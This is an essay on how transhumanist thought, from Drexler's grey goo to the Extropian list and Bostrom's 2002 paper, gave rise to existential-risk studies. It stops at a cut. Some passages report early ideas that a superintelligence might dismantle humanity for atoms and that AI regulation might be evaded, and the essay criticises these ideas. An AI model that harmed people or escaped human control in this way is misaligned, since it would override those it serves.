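# How transhumanist philosophy gave rise to the study of existential risk

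## Transhumanism, extinction and the ideas that connect them

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed present human limits of lifespan, intellect and feeling. Existential-risk studies is a young field of research on what could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and what can be done about it. Its founders were transhumanists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped to start the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he published the paper from which Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date existential-risk studies as a unified field, and in 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

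Bostrom saw no conflict between the two concerns. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which the Association published, Bostrom (2003) wrote that the technologies transhumanists look forward to might cause human extinction, and that transhumanists have a moral duty to promote efforts against existential risks. He had defined these the year before as events that would end intelligent life or permanently cripple its potential. Why hope for these technologies and the duty to guard against such risks might belong together depends on what transhumanists want and how philosophers value future lives.

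### What transhumanists hope for

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, before the movement existed, to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. The philosopher Max More, who led a circle that called itself the Extropians, arrived at the word independently in 1990. His meaning was bolder because it did not require people to remain human. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More recalls wanting the evolution of intelligent life to continue and speed up beyond its "currently human form".

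More describes transhumanism as an outgrowth of humanism. Humanists try to improve people through education and culture. Transhumanists want to use technology as well, and they treat human nature as one point on an evolutionary path and think no one owes it special loyalty. Bostrom's FAQ formally defines transhumanism in two parts. The first is a movement that affirms the possibility and desirability of improving the human condition through applied reason, above all by eliminating ageing and enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. The second is the study of the promises *and potential dangers* of the technologies that would do this. Bostrom also insists that people who would rather stay as they are should be able to.

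The FAQ defines a posthuman as a being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that it is no longer unambiguously human. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have disappeared. Writers also apply it to a whole civilisation of such beings, and "posthumanity" is the state of having reached that stage.

Life extension is the most familiar route to becoming posthuman. Doctors today mostly fight diseases one at a time, and a patient who survives cancer at 75 still has the body of a 75-year-old. Transhumanists want medicine to slow ageing itself, or to replace worn-out cells, using tools such as gene therapy and stem cells. Bostrom thinks that anyone who stayed healthy indefinitely and kept accumulating memories, skills and intelligence would probably grow into a posthuman. Someone who was as fit at 500 as at 30, and had spent the centuries learning, would have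 little in common with anybody alive now.

Mind uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, and the FAQ describes how this might work. A machine would first scan the brain in enough detail to record how its roughly hundred billion neurons connect, and probably also how strong each connection is. Neuroscientists would supply a working model of every type of neuron, showing which inputs make it fire. A powerful computer would then run the whole network, with a simulated body or a robot for contact with the world. In a more gradual version, engineers would replace neurons one by one until no biological ones remained. People disagree about whether the result would be the same person as the original, and some transhumanists doubt that uploading will ever work.

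If uploading did work, an upload on hardware a thousand times faster than a brain would experience almost three years in a day. It would not age, it could keep back-up copies, and it would need no food or housing. It could also reproduce by copying itself, which is why Bostrom warns that resources might quickly run short. A given stock of matter and energy could then support far more uploaded lives than biological ones, a possibility Bostrom includes in his 2003 argument about astronomical waste.

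### Putting a value on future lives

If everyone died tomorrow, the deaths alone would make it the worst event in history. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the absence of future generations would also be bad.

Total utilitarians think human extinction would be very bad. They believe the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being, so adding happy lives adds value. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, defined the greatest happiness as the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain. A world of 100 people, each with a well-being of 8, has a total of 800. A world of 200 people at 5 each has a total of 1,000, so total utilitarians prefer it, although everyone there is worse off than anyone in the smaller world. Sidgwick accepted this sort of trade and held that the population ought to grow past the point at which average happiness is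 highest. By the same reasoning, a world of a million people at 0.01 each, with lives barely worth living, is better than both because its total is 10,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this uncomfortable result the Repugnant Conclusion.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Jan Narveson, whom Beard and Torres quote, wrote that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". David Heyd, who defends a version of the view in *Genethics*, ties all value to the needs, interests and ideals of actual human beings and denies that anyone can ascribe it "to the world". Suppose a couple can either have a child, whose life would contain 50 units of well-being, or stay childless and be 5 units happier themselves. Total utilitarians count the 50 units and favour having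 the child. On the person-affecting view, those 50 units give no reason to have the child, because nobody misses out if the couple stay childless, so the couple's 5 units make staying childless the better outcome. On the same view, the deaths, pain and grief that extinction would cause still count fully, and they matter a great deal, but the loss of all later generations does not count.

The total view is less rooted in the utilitarian tradition than its modern prominence suggests. John Q (2026) points out in *Utilitarianism* that the early utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to John Stuart Mill, favoured limiting population. Their ally Francis Place took legal risks in the 1820s to publish advice on contraception. They counted the interests of the living and of children who would actually be born, and ignored hypothetical extra people whose existence might raise total welfare. John Q blames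 Sidgwick for the change. This is a fair point about the history, but it doesn't settle whether Sidgwick or his predecessors were right.

Economists commonly discount future benefits, so that a benefit counts for less the later it comes. At a rate of 5 percent a year, the value of a benefit *t* years away is divided by 1.05 to the power *t*. The divisor is about 131 after a century and about 39 billion after five centuries, so a single life today would outweigh several times the earth's present population living 500 years from now. There are good reasons to discount money, which people can invest, and to discount for the chance that the future never comes. Discounting well-being just because it comes later is much harder to defend. It also largely determines how much the distant future counts, since even at a tenth of a percent a year, a life ten thousand years from now counts for about 1/22,000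 as much as a life today.

The last tool is expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one rescue plan saves 5 people for certain, while another has a 1 percent chance of saving 1,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The second plan has an expected value of 10 lives, so someone who maximises expected value picks it despite its 99 percent chance of failure. When the stakes are large enough, a very unlikely outcome can determine the decision, which critics regard as the method's weakness.

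A total utilitarian who maximises expected value and does not discount the future must give great weight to even tiny changes in the chance that humanity survives. Someone who rejects any one of these commitments may still fear extinction, but loses much of the reason for giving it this extra weight. Philosophers had developed all of these ideas before there was an organised transhumanist movement.

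### Extinction before the transhumanists

For most of history, hardly anyone thought humanity could go extinct. The historian Thomas Moynihan traces this to a belief that value was indestructible (Hear This Idea podcast, *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*). People assumed either that God would not permit such a loss, or that the universe was so full of other minds that losing ours would hardly matter. Immanuel Kant was willing to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets was inhabited. Religious stories about the end of the world did not describe extinction either. An apocalypse is a deliberate act with a purpose, and some souls usually live on elsewhere, whereas extinction would be an accident, after which the universe would carry on without us.

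Science gradually eroded that confidence. Georges Cuvier showed that the elephant-like bones found in Siberia and North America belonged to extinct animals, and Charles Darwin placed humans among the animals. Novelists took up the idea of human extinction early. In 1826, Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, in which a plague helps to depopulate the world.

In 1874, Sidgwick called "a universal refusal to propagate the human species" the greatest of conceivable crimes from a utilitarian point of view, according to the sentence reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise. Historians of the field often say that he applied the phrase to human extinction, which is a broader claim. In the case Sidgwick described, nobody dies early or suffers violence, and the only loss is the people who would have lived later. A total utilitarian counts this as a loss, while someone with a person-affecting view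 will have trouble identifying a victim. Sidgwick's sentence concerns a deliberate choice and doesn't address accidental extinction or its probability.

The hydrogen bomb made human extinction a practical danger. On 9 July 1955, Bertrand Russell presented a warning in London that Albert Einstein and nine others had also signed. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) reported that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was now possible, and that its radioactive dust might spread over a very wide area. A war with such weapons "might quite possibly put an end to the human race". The manifesto called the destruction of great cities one of the "minor disasters" of such a war. The world might recover within a few centuries if everybody in London, New York and Moscow died, but there would be no recovery from universal death. Later writers would emphasize this distinction.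 The manifesto held out the hope of "a new Paradise" if humanity gave up war, but did not estimate how much would be lost if humanity died out.

Their purpose was political, and they had some success. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957 on. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, credit these meetings with laying vital groundwork for the test-ban treaty of 1963 and the non-proliferation treaty of 1968. Most scientists who raised alarms in those decades also worked on one danger at a time. Rachel Carson wrote about pesticides, and the Club of Rome about resource depletion.

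The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated how many future lives human extinction would prevent. He and his colleagues had calculated that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", with extinction as a real possibility. Some strategists were unmoved, because planners already expected several hundred million deaths and they considered killing everyone only about ten times worse. Sagan (1983) replied that this comparison left out everyone who would never be born. He assumed a static population, lives of about 100 years, and ten million years as the typical span of a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes and, with some five billion people alive at once (the figure his result implies), 500 trillion people. By this count, extinction would be a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions.

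Sagan offered the figure for use only if we must express extinction in numbers. He also named other measures of the loss, including culture, science, the planet's evolutionary history and the significance of our ancestors' lives. Someone who finds total utilitarianism repugnant could still agree with him on those grounds. But people kept using the number. In an expected-value calculation, it implies that cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 500 million lives.

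Parfit reached a similar conclusion a year later with a simpler argument. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. He thought the gap between the two wars was very much greater than the gap between peace and the first war, because the surviving 1 percent could rebuild, civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the earth may stay habitable for perhaps another billion. He supposed that most people would see the larger gap between peace and the first war, which is 99 times as large when measured in deaths. He therefore concluded that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think" (quoted by Hear This Idea). More than three decades later he went further, and wrote of future "supra-humans" who might achieve goods that nobody can yet imagine.

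By then others had tried to survey the dangers together. Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979) was, according to Beard and Bronson, the first non-fiction book to classify the entire range. The philosopher John Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996) was closer to an academic treatment. In it, Leslie went through the possible natural and man-made causes of extinction and argued with philosophers who doubted that extinction would be a loss. Beard and Torres name him among those who did most to lay the field's foundations.

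Leslie also defended the "doomsday argument", which rests on statistics alone. If 100 billion humans have lived so far and the final total will be 200 billion, a randomly chosen human has a one-in-two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If the total will be Sagan's 500 trillion, the chance is one in 5,000. Under the argument, because we are among the first 100 billion, we should multiply the odds of the smaller total relative to the larger by 2,500. Many philosophers reject the assumption that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from all humans who will ever live. If Leslie was right, an estimate of extinction risk based only on threats such as bombs and germs is too low.

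Asimov and Leslie had looked at the dangers side by side before 2002, but they lacked a single concept for everything that could permanently ruin humanity's future, whether or not anyone survived. Beard and Torres note that earlier work mostly dealt with particular threats, and that it focused on extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Earlier measures of loss had the same limit. If humanity lasted its full ten million years, with five billion people alive at a time, everyone might still age and die at around 100, with roughly the minds and bodies people have today. By Sagan's count of lives, nothing would have been lost, because all 500 trillion people would have lived, but a transhumanist would think humanity had missed almost everything worth achieving.

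## 1986–2000: danger becomes a subject among transhumanists

Some of the first people to worry in detail about the technologies transhumanists hope for also badly wanted them. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. He expected them to repair cells, extend life and make most goods very cheap, but he worried that an assembler could also build another assembler.

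Drexler imagined a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, with every copy then doing the same. The number of machines would double each round, reaching about 69 billion after 36 rounds, or ten hours. With unlimited raw material, they would weigh a ton within a day and more than the earth within two. Raw material is limited, but Drexler thought that tough artificial "bacteria" could feed on almost anything, outcompete real bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust within days.

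People soon called this the "grey goo" problem, and it remained associated with Drexler for decades. He eventually dismissed it as "an obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, though he still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns. In 1986 he was already worried about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. A state with assemblers and advanced AI could conquer its neighbours, and if it no longer needed workers or soldiers, it might get rid of most of its own people.

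### Why Drexler did not want a ban

Drexler considered ways of stopping this research and rejected them all. If some scientists abstained, others would carry on. Protesters could win a national ban only where the public has power over its government, so their success would hand the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide treaty looked better to him, but negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, in small steps that each bring medical, military or economic benefits. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require rare isotopes and large plants. Inspectors also couldn't rule out a breakthrough in somebody's basement. A country that tried to impose a ban by force would have to conquer nuclear-armed rivals and then watch the whole world, including itself, forever.

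He didn't want an all-out race either, because a secret Western programme would leak and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. He also didn't expect a balance of power to hold, since with fast replicators a lag of a single day could be fatal. He proposed that the democracies keep a comfortable lead, be as open as possible about their intentions, offer the Soviets a part in the work, and use the time to build defences.

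Engineers would start with sealed laboratories. Each would have a working space no wider than a human hair, enough for millions of assemblers, surrounded by layers of sensors and an explosive charge. Information could get out, but any attempt to open the laboratory would destroy the contents. People could safely test even voracious replicators. After a public review, they could release useful designs by programming "limited assemblers" to make them.

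The permanent defence would be an "active shield", a system of nanomachines that would destroy dangerous replicators much as white blood cells destroy germs. Drexler imagined engineers and hobbyists competing inside the sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others designing shields. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human engineering.

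Drexler's evidence that defence can succeed came mostly from biology. After a billion years of arms races between molecular machines, living things still defend themselves against viruses and bacteria. He admitted that such defences often fail, which weakens his analogy more than he acknowledged. A species can survive even if many of its members die of infection, but there is only one biosphere, and if a shield fails badly once, there may be no chance to try again. His plan also depends on the good behaviour of whoever is ahead, who would have more power than anyone in history. He knew this, and put his hopes in the institutions of liberal democracy.

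Still, he did not want to develop everything as fast as possible. He thought activists had an essential part to play in delaying particular threats until people had prepared for them. This position, neither simply for nor against technology, gave later transhumanists a way to take the dangers seriously without giving up their hopes.

Drexler and Christine Peterson started the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare for nanotechnology. In February 1999, they and ten others met in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for developing it safely. Their most important rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. An engineer could make a device depend on a broadcast signal or an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature, or give it an expiry date. The group also wanted designers to encrypt each replicator's blueprint so that any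 copying error would scramble it, preventing the machines from evolving.

The Foresight group modelled its guidelines on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review under those rules, although they didn't have to. The group declined to endorse a treaty, arguing that a ban that was 99.99 percent effective would leave the technology in the hands of the 0.01 percent who ignored it. That is a fair objection to bans, but anyone willing to break a treaty would presumably ignore voluntary guidelines too. Guidelines are better than a ban only if careful developers use their freedom to build defences that work, so the argument still depends heavily on Drexler's shield.

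### The Extropian list

Many of the people who discussed such things met on an email list run by Max More's Extropy Institute. The name is a play on "entropy", the tendency towards decay, which Extropians hoped to defy (Ough, 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). More's principles for the group included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order". The last was a favourite idea of free-market economists, and many members were libertarians.

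Bostrom joined the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, as did the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the future economist Robin Hanson, a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky and several people who later helped to create cryptocurrencies. Ough also counts Drexler as an Extropian. Discussion on the list was lively and largely uninhibited. In 1996 Bostrom sent it a racist email, for which he apologised in 2023.

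That August, Hanson announced on the list an essay about why we see no sign of life elsewhere in the universe. Suppose there are *N* places where life could have started and then spread far enough for us to notice. If each had a probability *p* of producing such a civilisation, we should expect to see about *Np* of them. We see none, so *p* is probably at most about 1/*N*, which Hanson put at around one in 10²⁰. Something between dead matter and a civilisation spreading through space must therefore be extremely hard to get past. He called it the Great Filter, and in a later version of the essay, *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), he asked "how far along this filter are we?"

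The answer matters because *p* is the product of the probabilities of all the steps. If the steps behind us, such as the origin of life and the evolution of large brains, have a combined probability of one in 10²⁰, the hard part is over. If their combined probability is one in 100,000, our own chance of spreading through space is only one in 10¹⁵. Finding life elsewhere would therefore be bad news for us, because it would suggest that the early steps are easier and more of the difficulty lies ahead. A week before Hanson announced his essay, NASA scientists had reported possible fossils in a meteorite from Mars. If life had started separately on two neighbouring planets, its origin could hardly be the difficult step.

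In his message of 13 August 1996, Bostrom recommended the essay to every transhumanist. He asked what could block the conclusion that our far future was "probably doomed" if life had arisen independently on Mars, and found three possibilities. There might be a hard step later, in the evolution of high intelligence. Advanced beings might lose interest in space because virtual worlds or drugs satisfied them completely. Or they might have spread everywhere in ways we can't see. He noted that only the first was compatible with what transhumanists typically expected of the far future. He then mentioned that intelligent life might almost always destroy itself once it becomes sophisticated enough, and added, "It would be interesting to list the ways in which this could happen." Five years later he had written such a list, although one sentence in an email isn't enough to show that the project began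 here.

Hanson answered the same day. He didn't think virtual worlds would keep everyone at home, because people living in them would still want more and more hardware to run on, and a single individual who wanted to spread would probably be enough to start an expansion. The members discussed mind uploading just as matter-of-factly. In another exchange on the filter, Hanson wondered whether uploads would evolve into many different forms, and guessed that they might remain general-purpose thinkers, much as some simple cells have stayed unspecialised for billions of years.

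The mood was less relaxed in September, when a member who wrote as Hara Ra suggested that the filter might lie ahead of us, perhaps in a vicious form of grey goo or in AIs that were not benevolent. Hanson replied that this was "a truly terrifying prospect" for an Extropian. Extropians had more to fear from it than most people, because they were counting on reaching the stars. If it was true, Hanson wrote, "we should become obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios", and he referred people to John Leslie's new book for a list.

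One member asked whether humanity could hope to avoid a doom that had befallen every other civilisation, and proposed trying something so absurd that no other civilisation would have thought of it, like cutting off the right arm of every newborn. Hanson said he would be very hard to persuade. He conceded that humanity might not be able to do much even if it understood the problem, but thought that hard times were no reason to give up.

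The Great Filter is weaker evidence of danger than it seemed in 1996. In 2018 Sandberg, Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argued in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" that we are extremely uncertain about the early steps. Once we account for that uncertainty, there is a substantial chance that we are alone in the observable universe, and an empty sky gives little reason to expect our own destruction. The 1996 essay had nonetheless persuaded some very optimistic people that they should study possible catastrophes.

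### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky was not yet one of them. On 18 November 1996, when he was 17, he announced to the list a web page whose "Interim Meaning of Life" was to "get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996). He took the idea of the Singularity from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It is the point at which technology creates intelligence greater than our own and the future becomes impossible to predict.

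Yudkowsky had assumed that minds far above ours would be ethical and would therefore look after us. By September 1998 he still assumed they would be ethical, but no longer that they would look after us. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that superintelligent beings might take humans apart for spare atoms simply because it was efficient, but he still wanted to go ahead. He asked whether it was "so horrible if humanity dies giving birth to something greater", since it was certain to die out sooner or later. He wrote that his best-guess commitment to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of these dark outcomes varied between 0 and 90 percent.

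This follows from what he believed, though it sounds reckless. If life has a meaning, an ethical superintelligence will serve it better than we can, and if it has none, nothing of value is at stake, so we should build the superintelligence either way. The argument leaves out the possibility that some things matter and that a superintelligence could be indifferent to them.

Fear of extinction made Yudkowsky want to build superhuman AI sooner. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) called nanotechnology the technology most likely to wipe out the human race and proposed first building a "seed AI", a program that would repeatedly redesign itself until it was smarter than any human. His target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system, "thus permanently preventing the Singularity". Like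 Bostrom soon afterwards, he judged a catastrophe by the future it would rule out, but he didn't count AI among the likely causes. He also wanted his allies to oppose regulation of AI and, if they lost, to evade it. In July 2000 he and his backers created the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to carry out a revised version of the plan.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was recommending "Friendly AI", which meant designing a system to be reliably good to people. He later described this as a precaution he had added without admitting he had been wrong. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he traced the real change to a science fiction story he was trying to write, whose plot depended on a physical effect that forced certain outcomes without any thought. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and concluded that all three "squeeze" the future into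 a narrow range of possibilities, but that the squeezing itself does not determine which range. A powerful AI would steer towards whatever its goal system specified. He decided that the design he had favoured since 1997, as far as it made sense at all, would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, dates this realisation to late 2002. He admits that his memory of the period is poor and that others have corrected it. The change may have been less clear-cut than he describes, but his emails and plans from 1996 to 2000 clearly show that he started out eager to build AI. Ough writes that Yudkowsky's excitement about AI "had turned to terror", and the institute he had set up to build a superintelligence as quickly as possible became a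 centre of research on how to keep one from killing everybody.

Some readers think this history is a reason to be cautious about Yudkowsky's later warnings. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, collected examples of dramatic predictions that Yudkowsky had made too confidently, without claiming that they were representative of his whole career. The race against nanotechnology is a good example, since the assemblers that were supposed to make AI so urgent had not arrived by the end of 2010. That failed forecast doesn't show that he was wrong about AI in 2002. His argument for speed had relied on the assumption that intelligence makes a mind ethical, which was weak regardless of how accurate his forecasts were.

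### The World Transhumanist Association and its Declaration

In early 1998, Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Pearce was best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), which proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. In *Una historia del pensamiento transhumanista* (2011), the Spanish edition of his 2005 history, Bostrom explains that they wanted a home for transhumanists of every political persuasion. They also wanted a more mature movement that academics could respect, without the cultishness that critics had seen in some of its earlier gatherings.

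The Extropy Institute centered on More's philosophy, and its politics put off many people who liked the rest of its ideas. Bostrom and Pearce's association didn't side with any political party and tried to get transhumanists to agree on a short common statement, the Transhumanist Declaration. The two groups were only partly rivals, since More and Sandberg were among the two dozen or so people who helped write the Declaration.

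The Association also launched the *Journal of Transhumanism*, later renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. It was peer-reviewed, so people could turn ideas from the mailing lists into papers that other scholars might cite. Bostrom published his 2002 paper on existential risks there. The FAQ was for a wider public. Bostrom wrote most of it, but more than fifty people commented on the drafts. It committed the movement to positions that members had previously left vague, and by the 2003 edition these included the duty to guard against existential risks.

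The Transhumanist Declaration included the fear of catastrophe from its first version in 1998, though that fear was not why Bostrom and Pearce started the Association. The Declaration said it would be tragic if the benefits of technology never arrived because of technophobia and "unnecessary prohibitions", and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct in some disaster or war involving advanced technologies. It did not say which would be worse. It held that people who were generally open to new technology had a better chance of turning it to their advantage than people who tried to ban it.

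By 2009 the Association had started calling itself Humanity+, and the new version of the Declaration no longer mentioned technophobia or prohibitions. The Declaration acknowledged that humanity faces serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies, and that realistic scenarios could lead to the loss of "most, or even all, of what we hold valuable". It called for reducing existential risks as an urgent and heavily funded priority, and added that we have moral responsibilities towards future generations. It also said that not all change is progress, which would have looked out of place among the Extropians' early principles.

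Bostrom's work between the two versions probably explains much of the difference. "Existential risk" was not an established term in 1998. But the 2009 Transhumanist Declaration also listed the preservation of life and health, the relief of grave suffering and the improvement of human wisdom as urgent priorities, rather than putting safety above everything else. It still supported speeding up beneficial technologies, and a transhumanist who worked only on ageing could endorse it.

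### Bill Joy's challenge

In April 2000 *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read *Engines of Creation* with enthusiasm years before. He became alarmed after meeting the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 and reading his predictions of machines that would surpass and merge with people. Joy took these predictions seriously and thought the people making them had badly underestimated the danger.

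Building an atomic bomb required rare materials, large factories and closely guarded information, but Joy believed that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need none of these. Small groups, or even individuals, would be able to do enormous harm using knowledge alone, and since their weapons could copy themselves, the harm from one mistake or malicious act could spread without limit. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Drexler had seen much of this in 1986, but Joy rejected his solution, an active shield. He argued that the shield would itself be extremely dangerous, because it might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere it was meant to protect.

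Joy concluded that if we can't defend ourselves, the only realistic alternative is "relinquishment", which meant giving up development of the technologies that are too dangerous and limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He doubted that near-immortality was worth the risk. His precedent for relinquishment was biological weapons, which the United States renounced unilaterally in 1969 and most countries later agreed to ban. He wanted a similar system of verification for the new technologies, and a code of conduct under which scientists would refuse to work on them.

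More replied the same year in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", arguing that relinquishment was unworkable, because no one could make the whole world comply, and wrong, because it would deny people cures for disease and ageing. He later developed this argument into his "proactionary principle", a rule for weighing the harm done by restricting a technology as well as the risks of the technology itself. His point about disease is the stronger of the two. About 50 million people were dying every year, and anyone who proposes to delay medicine for decades owes such people an explanation. But this doesn't answer Joy if he was right about the danger, because people would not live to benefit from the cures.

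Kurzweil conceded more to Joy. He thought that a general ban would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would do it, and that enforcing the ban would take a totalitarian government. But he was willing to give up particular technologies, citing Foresight's rule against replicators that can survive in the wild as an example. Drexler had doubted that anyone could find a natural line at which to stop nanotechnology, but Foresight, his own institute, had since drawn quite a clear one.

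Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, tried to calculate how serious the danger was. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas 2000) pointed out that machines devouring the biosphere would give off heat, and that faster machines would give off more, making them easier to detect. On his assumptions, replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4 degrees Celsius would need some 20 months to finish. That is far longer than the "matter of days" in Drexler's warning, and might leave time to respond if somebody was watching and had a response ready. Freitas recommended research into countermeasures and satellites to watch for the heat. He also called for what was effectively relinquishment, an immediate international moratorium on artificial life experiments using non-biological hardware.

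Foresight invited Joy to discuss its guidelines at a workshop in May 2000. He made constructive suggestions, including a requirement that developers carry insurance, and Neil Jacobstein incorporated Joy's comments into the next version. Jacobstein (2006) was still revising the document six years later.

By then the two sides agreed on more than their essays suggest. Both thought that self-replicating technology could be catastrophic and that some designs should never leave the laboratory. They disagreed about whether bans or defences were more likely to fail, and Joy's own example of biological weapons offers some evidence for each view. Most countries gave up these weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Drexler had feared that a ban on nanotechnology would lead to the same kind of cheating.

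Bostrom asked which dangers threatened humanity's whole future and what could be done about each. On 12 May 2001 he sent *Existential Risks*, a paper he had just presented at a Foresight gathering, to the Extropian mailing list. In it he set out to map the ways that the transition from a human to a "posthuman" society could go disastrously wrong.

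## 2001–2002: existential risk is defined by the loss of a posthuman future

Bostrom's first audiences for "Existential Risks" were people who hoped to become posthuman. In April 2001 he presented an early version at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, California. He then offered Foresight's readers a "beefed-up version" in writing, in a note titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute. When he sent the paper to the Extropian list in May, he included a spoiler warning for anyone planning to hear it in Berlin.

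The Berlin meeting was TransVision, a European transhumanist conference held that June. *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin* (Prengel, 2001) lists a talk by Bostrom called "How Things Could Go Horribly Wrong". Sandberg was to speak on the freedom to alter one's own body, and a biologist on ageing. An engineer was to present plans for a German cryonics facility, which would freeze the dead in the hope that future medicine could revive them.

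The new term caught on quickly. By August Yudkowsky was telling the Extropians that self-sufficient colonies in space would protect humanity from "a number of existential risks". In February 2002 Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, who had commented on a draft, recommended the paper on the list as "one of the more definitive works in this area". The paper came out that March in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

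Bostrom was then in Yale's philosophy department, but the Journal of Evolution and Technology was the transhumanists' own journal. He had been its first editor and Hanson its second. Early issues included an article on when computers would match the human brain and another on daily life among "Jupiter brains", hypothetical computers the size of planets. According to its *Journal History*, the journal, now called the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, welcomes subjects that mainstream journals avoid as too speculative. Its reviewers were unlikely to object to the hope of becoming posthuman. Bostrom did seek criticism more widely, and he thanked John Leslie, Bill Joy and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer.

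### Global and terminal risks

Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would be affected). The scope of a risk could be personal, local or global, and its intensity could be "endurable" or "terminal". People can recover from an endurable harm or learn to live with it, while a terminal harm destroys them or permanently cripples them. Of the six resulting categories, existential risks are those that are both global and terminal.

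| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counted permanent severe brain damage and life imprisonment, as well as death, as terminal harms to a person, because both drastically reduce someone's chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. He applied the same idea to humanity as a whole.

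Each risk also has a probability, by which Bostrom meant the best estimate available at the time. Some of the people who built the first atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counted the first test as the first man-made existential risk, because nobody could rule out the danger beforehand.

Even a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade would be endurable rather than terminal in Bostrom's sense, because humanity could eventually recover. He wrote that the worst catastrophes so far, including the world wars and the Black Death, were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" and had not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This claim is hard to accept unless the total includes everyone who might live in the future.

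His definition followed from the grid. An existential risk is one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because he wrote "intelligent life" and not "humans", human extinction would not count if worthy successors took our place. A dark age that ended after a thousand years would not count either, because the loss has to be permanent. He didn't define "potential", though in 2013 he revised the definition to specify a potential for *desirable* development.

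Bostrom thought existential risks needed a field of their own because the usual ways of managing danger would fail. People learned to cope with epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Safety from such disasters is also a global public good, so a country that pays for it gets only a small share of the benefit and is tempted to leave the work to others. Future generations would benefit as well. Bostrom noted that counting them would multiply the harm by a further factor that depends on how heavily we discount the future, but he did not choose a discount rate.

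Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's perspective to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. There is little sign of total utilitarianism in the 2002 paper, which contains no estimate of how many people might live in the future and no defence of the total view. Transhumanism is much more evident, because Bostrom built it into his classification of disasters.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

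Bostrom named existential disasters "bangs" and "whimpers" after T. S. Eliot's line that the world ends "Not with a bang but a whimper". He added "crunches" and "shrieks" from the title of a book on general relativity.

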